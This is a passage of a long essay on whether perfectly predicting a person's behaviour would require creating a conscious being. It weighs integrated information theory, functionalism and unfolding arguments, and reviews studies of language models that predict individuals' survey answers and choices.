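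Even a proof of the conjecture would not establish a hard limit. Krumm and Müller acknowledge that many universal computers might have to simulate John step by step while others might not, and a predictor built only for John wouldn't need to be universal. The conjecture also concerns only the exact reproduction of outputs, so it doesn't cover a predictor that correctly predicts 99.9% of his breakfasts.

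### From computing every step to being conscious

Even if somebody proved that predicting the friend's reflective answers requires computing every step of their thinking, it wouldn't follow that the computation was conscious. The middle column of Rule 30 may also require computing every step, but few people would think that filling in the rows on squared paper creates a mind. The conclusion that the computation is conscious needs a further premise, such as functionalism. If the computed steps play the same roles as the friend's thoughts, a functionalist can conclude that they are conscious. A supporter of integrated information theory could accept that every step is necessary and still deny that an ordinary computer running them is conscious. Similarly, Lloyd thinks a smartphone's operating system could meet his criteria for regarding itself as having free will without being conscious.

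A functionalist would also have to show that the steps a predictor can't skip are the conscious ones. In John's case, the part that is hard to predict might be the largely unconscious search that brings his wife to mind. His feelings and the omelette might then follow in much the same way every time, so a predictor could skip the steps that produce them.

Irreducibility would support the threshold argument only if the steps that a predictor can't skip were in the workings of the self-model. Such steps are most likely to occur in answers like the friend's at lunch. The friend tries a phrase, feels that it doesn't fit and drops it. Whether a phrase fits depends on what the friend takes their own experience to be.

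## An exact simulation on an ordinary computer

Suppose the predictor is a digital computer that stores every detail of the friend's brain and body that affects what they do, then calculates each following state in turn without skipping any. When someone asks the simulated friend what it is like to be them, the simulated friend laughs, tries a phrase, drops it and settles on another. If the computer starts from good enough measurements, its predictions reach the noise ceiling.

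For a functionalist, an exact simulation of the friend is the clearest case of a predictor that creates a conscious being, because the computer has states that play every role the friend's states play. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, implies that an ordinary computer could run the whole simulation without having the friend's experience. If even this computer isn't conscious, no level of predictive accuracy requires creating a conscious being.

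### What the theory measures

The theory starts from the features of experience and derives what a physical system must be like to have it. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, list five features of every experience: it exists for whoever has it, is specific, is a single whole, has definite borders, and has a structure. The theory turns each feature into a requirement about causes and effects. For example, because an experience is a single whole, the parts of a conscious system must affect one another so thoroughly that dividing the system would always lose something.

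Two small counters illustrate this. Each has two switches that can be set to 0 or 1, and each cycles through all four combinations.

| Count | Looped counter | One-way counter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | 00 |
| 2 | 01 | 01 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 11 |

In the looped counter, the left switch copies the right switch's last position, and the right switch takes the opposite of the left switch's last position, so each depends on the other. In the one-way counter, the right switch flips at every step, and the left switch flips whenever the right one was at 1. The left switch never affects the right one, so under the theory the pair is not a single whole. If each counter drove a display that showed the numbers 1 to 4, nobody could tell the counters apart by watching the displays.

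*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) works through a larger example, the circuit for an electronic tollbooth with eight states. Whether the circuit contains feedback depends only on which strings of 0s and 1s its designer uses to represent the states.

To measure integration, researchers write down how each possible state of a system leads to the next. They then look for the division into parts that makes the least difference to the system's effects on itself. The size of that difference is the system's integrated information, φₛ. If some division makes no difference, φₛ is zero. According to the theory, when candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest φₛ, called a complex, can be conscious. The amount of consciousness it has is a second number, Φ, which is the sum over the causes and effects of all its parts and combinations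 of parts, and over the ways those causes and effects overlap.

### A computer that copies four logic gates

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) uses these measures to compare a tiny system with a computer that simulates it. The target has four logic gates, P, Q, R and S, each either on or off, so it has 16 possible states. The computer has 117 units and the same basic design as an ordinary stored-program computer. Some of its registers hold the current states of the simulated gates, and others hold the rules for what follows each state. A selector circuit uses both to find the next state, and a clock controls when the registers change.

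The computer takes eight updates to compute one step of the target. Apart from this delay, the two go through the same sequence of states forever, so the computer predicts the four gates with 100% accuracy however far ahead it predicts.

Under the theory, the four gates form a single complex. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) gives its Φ as 391.25 ibits, the theory's unit. The computer as a whole has a φₛ of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. Even the sum of all 24 could be no more than 144, and the theory doesn't allow adding them, because each complex would have a separate experience.

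So, if the theory is right, the computer isn't completely free of experience. But Tononi and colleagues (2022), in *Only what exists can cause*, compare these small complexes to dust and write that they would be the same whatever the computer simulated. They would also be there if it were simulating the weather. Using the computer to predict the four gates therefore creates no new conscious being, so the computer counts as a non-conscious predictor.

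Findlay and colleagues repeated the comparison with a new target made of four units that follow Rule 110, a cellular automaton like Rule 30. The new target's causal structure was very different from the old one's, but the computer's was as simple as before.

Marshall and colleagues report that the computer also fails to match the target at coarser scales, where whole registers act as units and eight updates count as one step. These scales matter because a gate-by-gate analysis could miss a larger pattern. The theory requires each larger unit to be integrated in its own right, and the computer's integrated parts don't correspond to the gates it simulates. The design also routes many causes and effects through a few narrow channels.

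They argue that a bigger computer of the same design would have the same bottlenecks, however complicated its program. If so, a computer could simulate the friend neuron by neuron without having the friend's experience. This argument extends a result about four gates to a system with billions of parts, for which nobody can calculate φₛ exactly. The extension seems reasonable if the bottlenecks are what keep φₛ low. But the calculation shows only what the theory implies about computers, and isn't independent evidence that they lack experience.

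### The same program on a different chip

The theory doesn't require a conscious system to be alive. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense that we are. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether consciousness is possible in quantum computers or in neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate the way neurons connect.

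Suppose a builder runs the simulation of the friend on an ordinary server, then on a neuromorphic chip with a separate circuit for every neuron, and both predict the same words. If the chip's circuits affect one another as the friend's neurons do, the theory implies that the chip creates a second conscious being and the server doesn't. Any limit would then have to apply to the hardware, because a rule that banned predictors above a certain accuracy would ban the server along with the chip.

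Two chips could even go through exactly the same steps yet differ in consciousness. The theory predicts that silent neurons still contribute to experience as long as they are able to fire. If the same is true of circuits, an engineer could disable the circuits that stay silent during a particular prediction. The chip would make the same prediction but might be less conscious while making it.

### Removing the feedback

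An engineer can remove a network's integrated information by removing its feedback, even without changing the kind of hardware. A single unit can turn on a light when a doorbell rings and keep it on by feeding its output back to itself. The unit is on if the bell is ringing now or if the unit was on a second ago.

Ten units without feedback can do the same job, but only for ten seconds. The first unit is on if the bell rings in the first second. Each later unit is on if the bell rings in its own second or if the unit before it was on. The next unit in line controls the light each second. If the bell rings in the third second, the light comes on and stays on, as it did with a single unit.

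The engineer can replace a larger network in the same way, by making a copy of the whole network for each step and having each copy pass its state to the next. A network of 1,000 units that runs for 600 steps becomes a line of 600 copies, with 600,000 units in total. Nothing in the line affects anything before it, so its integrated information is zero.

In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues used this kind of replacement, which they called unfolding, to argue against integrated information theory. Scientists learn what people experience mainly from what those people say and do. A network and its unfolded version produce the same outputs, but the theory implies that the original may be conscious while the unfolded version can't be. No experiment that relies on reports could confirm this difference, so Doerig and colleagues concluded that the theory can't explain consciousness scientifically.

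Supporters of the theory accept that two systems can behave identically even if only one is conscious. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small systems that give the same outputs when counting coins. One has a Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, of 21.01 ibits. Another has no feedback and so, according to the theory, no experience.

A functionalist may think that the unfolded network is still conscious, because the line of copies goes through the same states as the original, but in different places. But not every replacement preserves those states. A network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy if the layer is wide enough. Such a network could in principle give the friend's responses over a finite period without going through anything like the friend's thoughts. It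 would then predict the friend very accurately without being conscious under either theory. Like the table of every response, it might be far too large to build, so it is evidence only against the claim that such prediction is impossible in principle.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes a position between the two theories. It treats systems with feedback differently from lookup tables and unfolded networks, and leaves open whether an ordinary stored-program computer qualifies as conscious.

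### A dilemma for theories of consciousness

Kleiner and Hoel argue in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) that unfolding is one case of a much wider problem, which arises because scientists test theories of consciousness by comparing predictions with reports. For instance, a theory might predict from a scan that the friend sees red, and the friend might press the button marked "red".

If a cellular automaton that presses the same buttons replaces the friend, the scientist infers the same experience as before, but the theory makes a different prediction because the insides have changed. The inference and the prediction no longer match, so the theory fails. Kleiner and Hoel argue that such a replacement exists for any theory whose predictions are independent of reports. If a theory's predictions depend entirely on reports, no mismatch can occur, so no experiment could count against the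 theory. Theories of consciousness therefore seem to be either already false or impossible to test.

A perfect non-conscious predictor of the friend would be one of these replacements, and no test of its answers could show that it wasn't conscious.

In his December 2025 paper, which uses tables to argue that language models aren't conscious, Hoel tries to avoid the dilemma by proposing that consciousness depends on continual learning. Lunch changes the friend slightly, so they will respond differently next time. A fixed program can't replace someone who learns. It would have to either store the changes, which means it is learning too, or receive the whole history with every new question, which means its input is different from the person's. A theory based on learning can also be tested. People sometimes learn things that don't yet show in their behaviour, so the theory's predictions can differ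 from what their reports suggest.

Hoel's rule against supplying the history makes sense for testing theories, but a predictor doesn't have to follow it. A program that never learns could receive a full transcript of the lunch before each prediction. If it were accurate enough, it could predict the friend and, on Hoel's account, not be conscious. An exact simulation is a harder case because it also reproduces the friend's learning. Hoel leaves open whether a computer simulation could replace someone who learns.

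### What defenders of the theory reply

Marius Usher and colleagues replied to Kleiner and Hoel in 2023 that the dilemma is too strong, because it would rule out the scientific study of consciousness in general. Hoel answers that this is a poor reason to reject a conclusion, and that a theory based on learning may avoid the dilemma.

A more promising reply is that how much trust a report deserves depends on who makes it. When the friend presses "red", scientists have good reason to believe the friend sees red, because they know from their own case that creatures like them have experiences. They don't have that reason to believe an unfolded network's report. They can therefore test a theory on people and then apply it to machines, as Marshall and colleagues recommend. This defence of the method seems sound, but the conclusions about machines can't be more reliable than the evidence from people.

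Some of that evidence is impressive. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, but people can be conscious without it, and its circuits are mostly separate modules with little feedback between them. In some seizures, neurons across the brain fire together and the person loses consciousness. This fits the theory because the brain can then enter few different states. The theory also led researchers to develop a test that stimulates the brain with magnetic pulses and records its electrical response. The test reliably distinguishes conscious from unconscious people, including people under anaesthesia.

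These findings support the claim that integration is correlated with consciousness in brains. They don't favor the theory over functionalism, because breaking up the brain's connections also changes the functions it can perform. Deciding between the theories would require evidence about a system that performs the same functions without the integration, such as the simulated friend, but its reports would be the same whichever theory is true.

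The theory's implications for simple systems also give some reason for caution. An XOR gate gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson recounts that Tononi accepted that a large enough square grid of such gates would be conscious. The grid's Φ is roughly the square root of the number of gates, so a million gates would have a Φ of about 1,000. The theory therefore implies that a grid with no intelligence has experiences, while a computer that reproduces everything the friend thinks has none. Kleiner and Hoel point out that a surprising prediction doesn't refute a theory by itself. But many people would rather reject the theory than accept both conclusions, and anyone who relies on it to conclude that simulating people is harmless is taking a moral risk.

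### Judging by behaviour

The opposite approach ignores what is inside a system. In *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, Salom (2020) examines what follows if classical physics is enough to explain consciousness. Salom imagines Data, the android from *Star Trek*, standing next to Brent Spiner, the actor who plays him. This Data shows emotions, reports his feelings and puzzles over his own consciousness, as a person does. Salom argues that someone who thinks classical physics is the whole story can't say that Spiner is conscious and Data isn't, because no objective test of their experience could support the distinction.

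Salom then extends the argument from the android to a simulation. An ordinary computer could control Data's body from the next room, since the computer's location doesn't affect his behaviour. Someone could then replace the signals from his eyes and ears with signals from a simulated room, and finally remove the body. If Data was conscious at the start, Salom sees no step at which his consciousness would end.

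This reasoning would limit how accurately a predictor could predict the friend without being conscious. A predictor that could predict what the friend would do in any situation could also control an android that behaved like the friend. At some overall accuracy, the android would pass for a person, and the predictor would have to be conscious however it worked, even if it only looked up answers in a table.

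The first step is the weak point, because behaviour isn't the only objective fact about Data. An engineer can open him up and see how his parts affect one another. Salom replies that defining consciousness as having a humanlike nervous system would miss what people mean by the word. That is true, but functionalism and integrated information theory are claims about which internal organisation experience depends on, not definitions of this kind. Somebody who believes in classical physics can accept either.

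Salom doesn't accept the premise about classical physics. The argument eventually implies that writing down a certain long sequence of digits would produce as much experience as a working brain. Salom takes this as a reason to think that classical physics can't explain consciousness, so it would be wrong to cite the paper as support for conscious simulations.

### Simulated storms

The philosopher John Searle remarked that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Tononi and Koch (2014) similarly write in *Consciousness* that a computer simulating a giant star doesn't bend the space around it, and that, for the same reason, a simulated brain isn't conscious.

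Functionalists answer that experience may be more like addition than rain, since simulated addition is still addition. They think that being embarrassed, unlike being wet, is a matter of how a system is organised.

Integrated information theory gives a reason to side with Searle, because the simulation describes the friend's physical causes and effects but doesn't have them. Searle's own reason is that brains have special biological causal powers, though Aaronson complains that Searle doesn't say what these are. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* describes a related view, biological naturalism, which holds that only living things can be conscious.

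Chandaria and colleagues sort such disagreements by the level of description on which consciousness is thought to depend. Their five levels are behaviour, computation, internal causal structure, the living organism, and the organism together with its environment. An exact digital simulation shares the friend's behaviour and computations, but may share none of the other three. The choice of level makes a great difference. When they tried different assumptions about current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8. They offer these figures only to illustrate how much the result depends on the assumptions.

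Anyone who concludes from Searle's argument that perfect prediction is possible without consciousness must also assume that computers can calculate whatever brains do. An argument by the philosopher O'Brien, discussed on the blog Conscious Entities (2014), explicitly assumes that a computer can simulate any physical process to any desired precision. If some brain process were an exception, the simulation might be neither conscious nor accurate.

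### Consciousness and irreversible processes

In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson speculates about a different physical requirement, mainly because it would solve several puzzles at once. One puzzle involves a kind of encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Suppose a computer simulates the friend under this encryption, and somebody hides the only key in another galaxy. To everyone here, the computer is turning one random-looking string into another. A functionalist seems to have to say that it still produces the friend's experience.

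Aaronson suggests that a conscious system must constantly and irreversibly amplify microscopic events into lasting, large-scale records. A Geiger counter also does this when it clicks, but it has what he calls a "clean digital abstraction layer". This is a description that an outsider can obtain without destroying the system, and that predicts its behavior very accurately while treating quantum events as ordinary random noise. Computers have such a layer too. Aaronson considers it an open question whether brains do.

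If he is right, the features that make a system easy to copy and predict are also evidence that it isn't conscious. The computer simulating the friend would have no experience, unlike the friend. The friend's behavior might also depend on microscopic details that no predictor could measure. In that case the simulation wouldn't be exact, and the noise ceiling would be lower for every predictor, as with the no-cloning theorem.

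A quantum computer might reveal what a simulated person would say while hardly running the simulation. Suppose it queries a simulation of the friend answering a yes-or-no question 100 times, each time with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of running the simulation. If the answer is yes, the queries reveal it with only about a 1% total chance that the simulation ever ran. If the answer is no, the method doesn't keep the chance that low. Aaronson asks whether the simulated friend was conscious only in that 1% or whether the whole system was, and he doesn't claim to know. In the first case, a predictor could sometimes foresee a choice perfectly with only a small chance of creating anyone.

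The views differ both on whether the exact simulation is conscious and on what that means for a limit:

| View | Is the exact simulation conscious? | What follows for a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Yes | There is a limit only if no differently organised predictor does as well |
| Integrated information theory | Not on an ordinary computer | No hard limit, and consciousness depends on the hardware |
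| Intrinsic computational functionalism | Perhaps, depending on the computer | No hard limit over a finite horizon, because an unfolded network can give the same answers |
| Continual learning (Hoel) | Open | A program that never learns might predict just as well from a full transcript |
| Judging by behaviour | Yes | Any predictor that could pass for the target is conscious |
| Biological naturalism | No | No hard limit, if computers can calculate whatever brains do |
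| Irreversible processes (Aaronson) | No | The noise ceiling may be low, but it is the same for every predictor |

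## Statistical models and language models that predict real people

Nobody has built an exact simulation of a person, but researchers have measured how well much cruder programs predict real people. Most of the recent programs are language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. They can also guess how a person would answer a question if they are given some information about that person.

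### Agents built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their childhood, family, work and opinions, and the average participant said about 6,500 words. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes and behaviour. They also took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

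To predict a participant's answers, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o the whole interview and told it to answer as that person would. Its answers matched the participants' on 68.85% of 177 survey questions. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they gave the same answer on 81.25% of the questions. The study's main result, 0.85, is the first figure divided by the second.

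In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues switched to a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and dropped 27 questions that were nearly identical to questions in the interview. Given only the interview, the model matched 69.4% of the answers to the other 150 questions. Given the interview and the participant's other survey answers, it matched 72.8%. An open model further trained on participants' own responses matched 75.2%. A model given only a person's age, gender, race and politics matched 60.4%, barely better than the 59.3% from always choosing the most common answer.

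Much of this success seems to come from facts about people's lives. The interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. If a participant says they are a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. Reducing each interview to bullet points lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 68.7%, and randomly deleting 80% of the transcript lowered it to 67.1%. A predictor that works this way is more like the doctor who writes notes about a patient than like a running copy of the patient.

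### How often people repeat their own answers

If people change their answers within two weeks, a program can't be expected to predict every answer correctly, so researchers divide its accuracy by the rate at which people give the same answers again. This adjusted score can make the program seem much more accurate than the raw score does.

In the revised study, the average participant repeated about 119 of their 150 answers, or 79.5%. The model given interviews and surveys matched about 109, a raw score of 72.8% and a relative score of 109/119, or 92%. Always guessing the most common answer matches 89, a relative score of 75%, without using any information about the individual. A fairer measure of personal prediction is how much of the gap between 89 and 119 a predictor closes.

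| Predictor | Raw score | Relative to people's own repeats | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Model with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Model with interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Model trained further on participants' responses | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A predictor can be more accurate than the repeat rate, so the repeat rate isn't quite the noise ceiling. Suppose the friend from the café has a 90% chance of ordering soup each Tuesday, independent of other weeks, and otherwise orders salad. The best predictor always predicts soup and is right 90% of the time. But the orders on two Tuesdays match only 82% of the time (81% for soup twice plus 1% for salad twice). The best predictor's relative score would be 90% divided by 82%, or about 110%.

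If a person answers the same question twice, independently and with the same odds each time, the chance that the answers match is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the options. That sum is at most the probability of the most likely answer and at least the square of that probability. A repeat rate of 79.5% therefore puts the ceiling on prediction accuracy between 79.5% and about 89%.

Real answers may not be independent, because participants may remember what they said and stick to it. They would then repeat themselves more often than their opinions alone would lead them to, so the true ceiling on prediction accuracy could be lower. It could also be higher, because a brain scan might detect a passing mood that changes an answer, which an interview from weeks earlier could not capture.

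### Why survey scores say little about conversation

The original survey questions had 3.7 answer options on average, but the question "What is it like to be you?" has none. The friend would probably use different words if asked again in two weeks, so their repeat rate for exact wording would be close to zero and the relative score wouldn't work. Researchers could score the meaning instead, but then the result would depend on how similar two answers have to be to count as a match.

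A high average score doesn't show whether the program can predict unusual decisions, because they hardly affect the average. The same is true of the 50 reflective choices among a target's 1,000 actions.

The economic games come closer to real decisions. In one of them, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to give someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prompted models' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everybody was off by 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. So two hours of life story and more than a hundred survey answers didn't help the models predict how far a player would depart from the average. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' tendency to overestimate how much players maximise their earnings.

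### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained the language model Llama to predict people's choices in psychological experiments and called the result Centaur. They collected 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices, and wrote out each person's session as text. They trained Centaur on data from nine-tenths of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its input included a participant's earlier choices in the session, but no interviews.

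The researchers scored each model by the probability it assigned to the choice a participant actually made. They averaged the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58 and a collection of psychologists' models 0.56. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the actual choice, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models.

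Predicting the next choice doesn't guarantee that a model can predict a whole session. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested this with a gambling task in which the first of two options pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the odds swap after 50 rounds. A player might pick the first option for 55 rounds, notice the change and pick the second for the other 45. A rule that always predicts the player's previous choice gets 98 of the last 99 rounds right. If the rule has to work from its own predictions instead, it never switches and gets only 54 right.

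Centaur had a milder version of this weakness. It predicted single choices better than Llama did, but when it played the game by itself it adapted less well to the swap, and in some runs not at all. The comparison data for this game came from a standard learning model, not from people. In a second game, though, Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur also played differently from real people. Binz and colleagues had reported a good match on the same kind of game, with average scores of 54.1 for Centaur and 52.8 for people. Both findings can be true because two players can score about the same while making different choices. Accurate prediction of the next choice is therefore weak evidence that a model can accurately predict a long series of choices.

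Other critics doubt that Centaur understands the tasks. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that its basic limitation is how it handles instructions. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, they changed multiple-choice questions to tell the model "Please choose option A", and their work suggests Centaur had become very good at memorising patterns. Ding compares it to a student who learns tricks for an exam. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were quite unlike people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

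*Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. That is a serious criticism for psychologists who want to explain the mind, but it would also mean that Centaur predicts choices without reproducing how people make them, which would support doubts that accurate prediction needs a conscious process. However, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) warns that matching outputs can't distinguish a system with cognition from one without it, so Centaur's scores alone don't show which kind of system it is.

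### Digital twins

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a digital twin as a model that uses one person's real answers to predict how that person would answer new questions. One public collection, Twin-2K-500, contains more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), basic twins built from this collection were 71.7% accurate, about 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers.

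*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave these twins a harder test. The same people took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. The accuracy score gives partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that predicts 6 when the person answers 5 is off by one point out of a possible six, so it scores 0.833.

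| Information the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The difference between the first two accuracies is small enough to be due to chance. The correlation measures how well the twins predict who will answer higher than whom. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only demographics might predict 3 for both. The full twins might predict 3 and 5, which are in the right order but still one point off for each person.

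The twins' answers were closer to those of a model that had no information about the person than to the person's own. The twins also tended to answer factual questions correctly when the real participants got them wrong. Changing the underlying model, including to Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help much.

### Results from 2026

Better methods have since removed part of that weakness, at least on surveys. In the 2026 revision, a model given only a person's demographics matched the person on 61% of answers and matched a model given no information about the person on 75%. Adding the person's interview and survey answers raised the match with the person to 73% and lowered the match with the generic model to 64%.

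For a much larger test, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. Telling models a participant's age, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results made almost no difference to how well they predicted that participant. This may not contradict the interview study, where demographics also added little. Summary facts about a person may be much less useful than what the person says at length.

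*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct attempt so far to build a general predictor of individuals. Its model, Chiron, learned from questionnaires, personal writing and social media posts. Across 29 kinds of behaviour, Chiron's accuracy at predicting individuals was 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models. It also outperformed those models on kinds of behaviour left out of its prediction training. Its score can't be compared directly with the interview agents' 72.8%, because the questions and answer options were different.

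Two other studies give reasons to interpret average scores carefully. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds that models predicting personality traits often have low average error only because their predictions stay close to what is typical of people in general. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that a change can improve predictions of individuals while making the simulated population less realistic, or the reverse.

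### Whether predicting words requires modelling thought

Some people expect language models to learn to model thought just by getting better at predicting text. Training raises the probability a model gives to the word that actually comes next. The model can learn grammar and stock phrases first, but what people write also depends on what they know, want and feel. Once the model has learned the easier patterns, it can improve further only by keeping track of these things.

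Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A scientist runs an experiment and writes down the result, whereas a model has to predict the result from the text before it. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires detailed information about that person. Predicting all human writing perfectly would therefore take more intelligence than being one of the humans who wrote it.

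The argument is convincing about perfect prediction but less so about actual training, because a model can become excellent at predicting text in general long before it has to represent anyone's self-model in detail. Suppose knowing the friend's mood would raise the probability the model gives to one word in every hundred from 50% to 100%. That would save one bit per hundred words. At roughly one bit per character, a hundred words contain about 600 bits, so a model that ignored moods entirely would score less than 0.2% worse. It might still fail on the words that matter most to the threshold argument, such as the friend's answer at lunch.

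Yudkowsky also compares a predictor to an actress who plays the person she is predicting. She acts out the mistakes she expects that person to make, without being equally prone to them herself. The same could be true of feelings, since an actress can play grief without grieving. But she is conscious and has probably felt grief, so the comparison doesn't show that something without any conscious experience could give the same performance.

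### Playing a role without being the character

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues develop the idea that a chatbot is acting. They consider a chatbot that plays twenty questions and says it has thought of an object. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits everything it has said. An honest human player would have had one object in mind from the start. On this view, the model keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation continues.

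A model that plays the friend may likewise have no settled mood when it says "I'm fine." If someone has it continue the conversation ten times, the friend it plays might turn out to be tired in six versions and cheerful in four. That could be a good forecast if the real friend is tired on six such days out of ten, even without any definite version of the friend being in either mood.

*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) describes Centaur in similar terms. Centaur is given the beginning of a story about somebody taking part in an experiment and predicts how the story continues, but it doesn't take part in any experiment itself.

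The role-play view explains how a model can talk like a conscious being without being one, but it doesn't prove that this is what happens. To keep a character's grief, plans and memories consistent through a long conversation, the model playing the character may need more and more of the organisation that a functionalist thinks makes a person conscious. In a later paper, *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan asks whether it ever makes sense to call such a character conscious, given that it is "merely" role play.

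Binz and colleagues found in 2026 that the further training companies use to turn a language model into a helpful assistant consistently makes it worse at predicting people. The effect was small in older Qwen models and larger in newer ones. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the human biases the original model had learned. The finding also fits the idea that these systems play roles, since a model trained to play one character, a knowledgeable assistant, may be worse at playing anyone else.

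### Representing a mental state and being in it

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it represents what people think or feel. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) studies how a version of Llama processes short stories in which two characters each change an object, sometimes without the other knowing. The model marks each character, object and change with an internal tag for its order in the story. When asked what a character believes, the model uses these tags to look up the answer. If one character can see the other, the model adds information about what the other character did.

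This is good evidence that the model represents beliefs, and it shows how representing a belief differs from having it. Suppose one character thinks a bottle is empty, but the other has just filled it. A model can answer correctly about both the first character's belief and the bottle, so it represents the false belief without relying on it. The method looks more like keeping track of who believes what than like holding a mistaken belief.

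Ye and colleagues built Chiron, a language model with an added component that estimates 109 psychological traits and states, including anxiety and anger, directly from the model's internal activity after it processes a person's writing. Across nine traits and states, the estimates correlated with people's own reports at 0.39 on average, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for leading general-purpose models. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation between people. The researchers trained Chiron to produce these estimates, so the result doesn't show that other language models represent the same states as clearly.

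When the friend is anxious, their heart beats faster, they find it hard to concentrate and they want to leave the restaurant. Chiron's number for the friend's anxiety helps to predict that they will decline dessert, but it has none of those effects on Chiron. A functionalist should therefore ask what a representation does inside the model, since being able to read a state from the representation isn't enough to show that the model has that state. If a future predictor had a part that captured its attention, interrupted its other processes and made it try to escape, as anxiety does in people, the case for its being conscious would be much stronger.

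Binz and colleagues found in 2025 that Centaur's internal activity predicts brain scans better than the original Llama's does, including scans of people who were making choices. This result is hard to interpret, because two systems that track the same rewards and options will have related internal activity even if only one of them experiences winning.

### What these accuracies can rule out

If current language models aren't conscious, the interview study shows that a non-conscious predictor got 75.2% of the survey answers right. Any limit on how accurately non-conscious predictors can predict those answers must therefore be at least 75.2%. If people's repeated answers are independent, the ceiling on accuracy is only 4 to 14 percentage points higher, so any limit below that ceiling must fall within this range. Supporters of integrated information theory can reason this way about models on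 ordinary computers, and so can anyone who accepts Hoel's argument against language model consciousness.

Someone who thinks a language model may be conscious can't use that figure. They can use methods that almost nobody thinks are conscious, such as always naming the most common answer, but on these questions that gives a lower bound of only 59.3%.

None of these figures sets a lower bound on how accurately conversation or difficult personal decisions can be predicted. A limit on accuracy could be 80% for survey answers and 20% for the friend's exact words over lunch.

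### Whether progress has stopped

If non-conscious predictors had a hard limit, we might expect them to improve for a while and then stop below the noise ceiling. There are some hints of this. Park and colleagues gave the same 50 interviews to a series of OpenAI models, and accuracy rose by 5.0 percentage points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, reaching 70%. Claude Opus 5.5, from a different company, also reached 70%. The participants matched their own answers 80% of the time.

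The models were most likely limited by missing information, since an interview doesn't cover everything in a survey. In the full sample, survey answers and further training both raised accuracy. This limit isn't a limit on non-conscious prediction, because the same kind of program can exceed it with more data or better training.

Other apparent plateaus have ordinary explanations too. Binz and colleagues cite evidence that in some areas more powerful models have stopped becoming more human-like, or have become less so. But in their own data, models that haven't had assistant training keep improving from one generation to the next. On the economic games, where personal information didn't help, the errors came largely from predicting choices that were too rational.

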